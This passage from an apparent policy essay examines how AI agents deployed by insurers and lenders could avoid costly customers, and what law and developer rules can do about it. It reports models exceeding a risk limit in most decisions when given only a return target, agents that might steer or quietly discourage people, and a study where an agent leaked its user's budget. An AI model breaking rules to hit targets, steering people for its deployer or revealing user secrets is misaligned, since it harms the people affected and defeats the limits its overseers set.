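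Pressure to break a rule came from the user, from someone else in the scenario, or only from the goal. When nobody asked the models to break a rule, they still broke one in 10 to 30 percent of their decisions, depending on the model. In some cases, a model managing investments had to keep a risky holding below a limit. All eight models refused when the user asked them to exceed the limit. When given only a target return, two exceeded the limit in more than 90 percent of their decisions. A model that refuses an explicit request to avoid sick customers might still avoid them to meet a target. The experiment does not test this directly, because it counted broken rules, and many ways of avoiding costly people are legal.

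### What an agent adds to a score

A scoring model produces a number, and people decide what to do with it. An AI agent can also act, for example by sending messages, scheduling appointments or changing an offer. If an institution gives an agent these abilities and asks it to reduce losses, the agent may find ways to avoid costly people that nobody suggested, such as answering some customers more slowly than others. This is an inference from the incentives in health insurance and from how models behave when given a target. No experiment described here shows an agent doing this to costly people.

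An AI agent could make it cheaper for an institution to avoid costly people. Suppose a health plan must spend $200 of an employee's time to identify and discourage one member. The plan will ignore members on whom it expects to lose less than that. If an agent can do the same work for $5, many more members become worth avoiding. The plan would still face legal risk and possible damage to its reputation, which may be the larger part of the cost.

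Giving a task to an agent also removes people who might have objected to it. At Mount St. Mary's, the president's plan failed because staff objected and nobody supplied the names. An agent with access to the survey could have produced a list in minutes. It might also have refused, but So's results suggest that whether it did would depend partly on which model the university had chosen.

Intent would become harder to prove. Since July 2026, the federal regulations on equal access to credit have covered only intentional discrimination. If an agent learns that slow replies discourage applicants who are likely to default, and most of those applicants belong to one ethnic group, it could discourage members of that group without any employee intending or knowing about it. But an agent's instructions and actions can leave a more complete record than a telephone call to a broker. The record helps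 only if the deployer keeps it and a court or regulator can obtain it.

### Changing the goal through law and payment

Some people would use law and payment rules to change the institution's incentives. If a health plan's payment for each member matches that member's expected cost, a system that pursues the plan's profit will look for ways to help costly members instead of losing them. This remedy doesn't require anyone to inspect the system or trust the company that runs it.

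Even with payment formulas, some members still cost more than they bring in, and a capable agent would be good at finding them. Laws can forbid particular acts, but an agent can try many others that lawmakers did not foresee. Enforcement is also slow. The Lokken case began in November 2023 and may not reach trial before December 2027.

### Relying on the deployer

The deployer knows the most about what its agent does. The deployer can restrict the agent's tools, check who leaves after dealing with it, and require a person to approve certain actions. It can also change how it measures the agent's success. For example, a health plan could credit an agent with the $1,600 saved by the care program but give it no credit when a costly member leaves. The agent would then gain nothing from the departure, although the plan would still benefit.

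The objection is that a health plan has little reason to restrain an agent that avoids costly members. A plan that profits from avoidance may prefer not to know how its agent reduces losses, and an internal review board reports to the same managers as everyone else. Competition makes this worse, because a plan that restrains its agent may end up with the costly members its rivals drive away. A deployer's own controls are most useful against avoidance it did not want, such as avoidance caused by a hospital's badly chosen prediction target.

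### Rules written by developers

The companies that build general-purpose models publish rules for how the models should treat people. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, distinguishes between the parties whose instructions Claude acts on (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users who talk to it) and everyone else. A business may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Anthropic also asks Claude not to harm or deceive outsiders on behalf of those it works for. OpenAI reorganized its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026, making faithfulness to human intent the foundation and putting harm minimization, honesty and care among the other values.

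Such rules apply wherever a business uses the model, even if local law is weak. But their most specific protections are for users, and the people being scored often aren't users. An insurer's member is a user when asking its chatbot about a refused claim, but not when the insurer's agent ranks 10,000 members overnight. In the second case, members have to rely on the more general rules about harm to others.

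Those general rules are hard to apply to avoidance. Turning down a loan can be ordinary underwriting, a kindness to the borrower or unlawful discrimination, and the model may lack the information to distinguish them. It may also be given only one step of a larger effort. A request to advertise a health plan at gyms looks harmless on its own, but it can be part of an effort to attract healthy people. A developer that forbade all selection by risk would be a private company settling a question on which economists, insurers and philosophers disagree, and the deployer could then switch to a different model. The rules also do not cover a specialized forecasting program like nH Predict, which outputs an estimate and receives no instructions that it could refuse.

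### A duty of loyalty

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers another approach. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty to the person they act for and may not profit at that person's expense. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) apply this duty to AI agents that shop for a user. Suppose a user wants to buy something for less than $500, and the agent finds it for $425 and $450. If the agent chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs it has a deal with that seller, it has failed the user, who may never learn of the lower offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the law. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training goals of being helpful, honest and harmless do not cover this conflict, and that developers should add loyalty to them.

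Many people scored by prediction models deal with an AI system that acts for the institution rather than for them. An insurer's AI agent, for example, is dangerous to a costly member because it pursues the insurer's goals. Lawmakers could give the agent a legal duty to the member instead, but the interests of the insurer and the member conflict over every disputed claim. An insurer also has to treat its members consistently. An agent that acted for each member separately would approve whatever that member wanted, and the other members would pay for it.

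A narrower duty seems more workable. When a company's agent advises someone on which plan to choose or whether to appeal, the person reasonably relies on it, so the law could forbid the agent from steering them for the company's benefit. Agency law's concern with disclosure is also useful because, as Riedl and Desai explain, an outsider who deals with an agent needs to know whom it represents. A patient who knows that an assistant works for the insurer can at least ask someone else. A court can penalize a disloyal human agent but not a program, so any such duty would have to fall on the company using it.

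### An agent for the scored person

People could also have their own AI agents, which might compare drug lists before a user joins a health plan or flag a loan offer with worse terms than rival lenders'. Appeals are probably the most promising use. Private Medicare plans reverse most of the denials that patients challenge, but patients challenge only about one in eight. If agents raised that share to half, and only half of the appeals succeeded, patients would overturn about 800,000 of 3.2 million denials, compared with roughly 310,000 now.

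An agent has to keep its user's secrets to be of use against an insurer or lender. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether agents do. In a negotiation over rent, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget. It also changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements. The researchers trained smaller models against another model that tried to extract private facts from their replies. They measured leakage as

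*L* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the importance of a private fact, from 1 to 3, and *sᵢ* is how much of it the other side can recover from the reply, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent is asking about insurance and should hide a planned operation (importance 3), a budget (2) and a moving date (1). If it reveals the operation completely, the budget not at all and a third of the information about the date, *L* is 3.33 divided by 6, or about 0.56.

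The training rewarded progress on the task, *U*, minus half of the leakage. A reply that completes the task (*U* = 1) and leaks 0.56 scores about 0.72, while a reply that leaks nothing but makes less progress (*U* = 0.67) scores 0.67. With these weights, an agent could learn to reveal the operation to complete the task. Training still reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. However, the opposing model started with no information about the user, whereas a health insurer may already have years of the person's medical bills, which an agent cannot hide.

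If everyone had a good agent, some of the benefit would be lost to a contest like the one between rival insurers, in which both sides pay for more computing and neither gains an advantage. Agents could also increase adverse selection. An agent with detailed information about its user's health might advise a sick person to buy generous cover and a healthy person to leave the pool, as Ann and Ben did. The people who most need an agent may also be the least able to use one. Members of the Lokken class, for example, would be mostly old and ill, in a nursing facility, with a few days to decide whether to appeal, go home or pay for the next night themselves.
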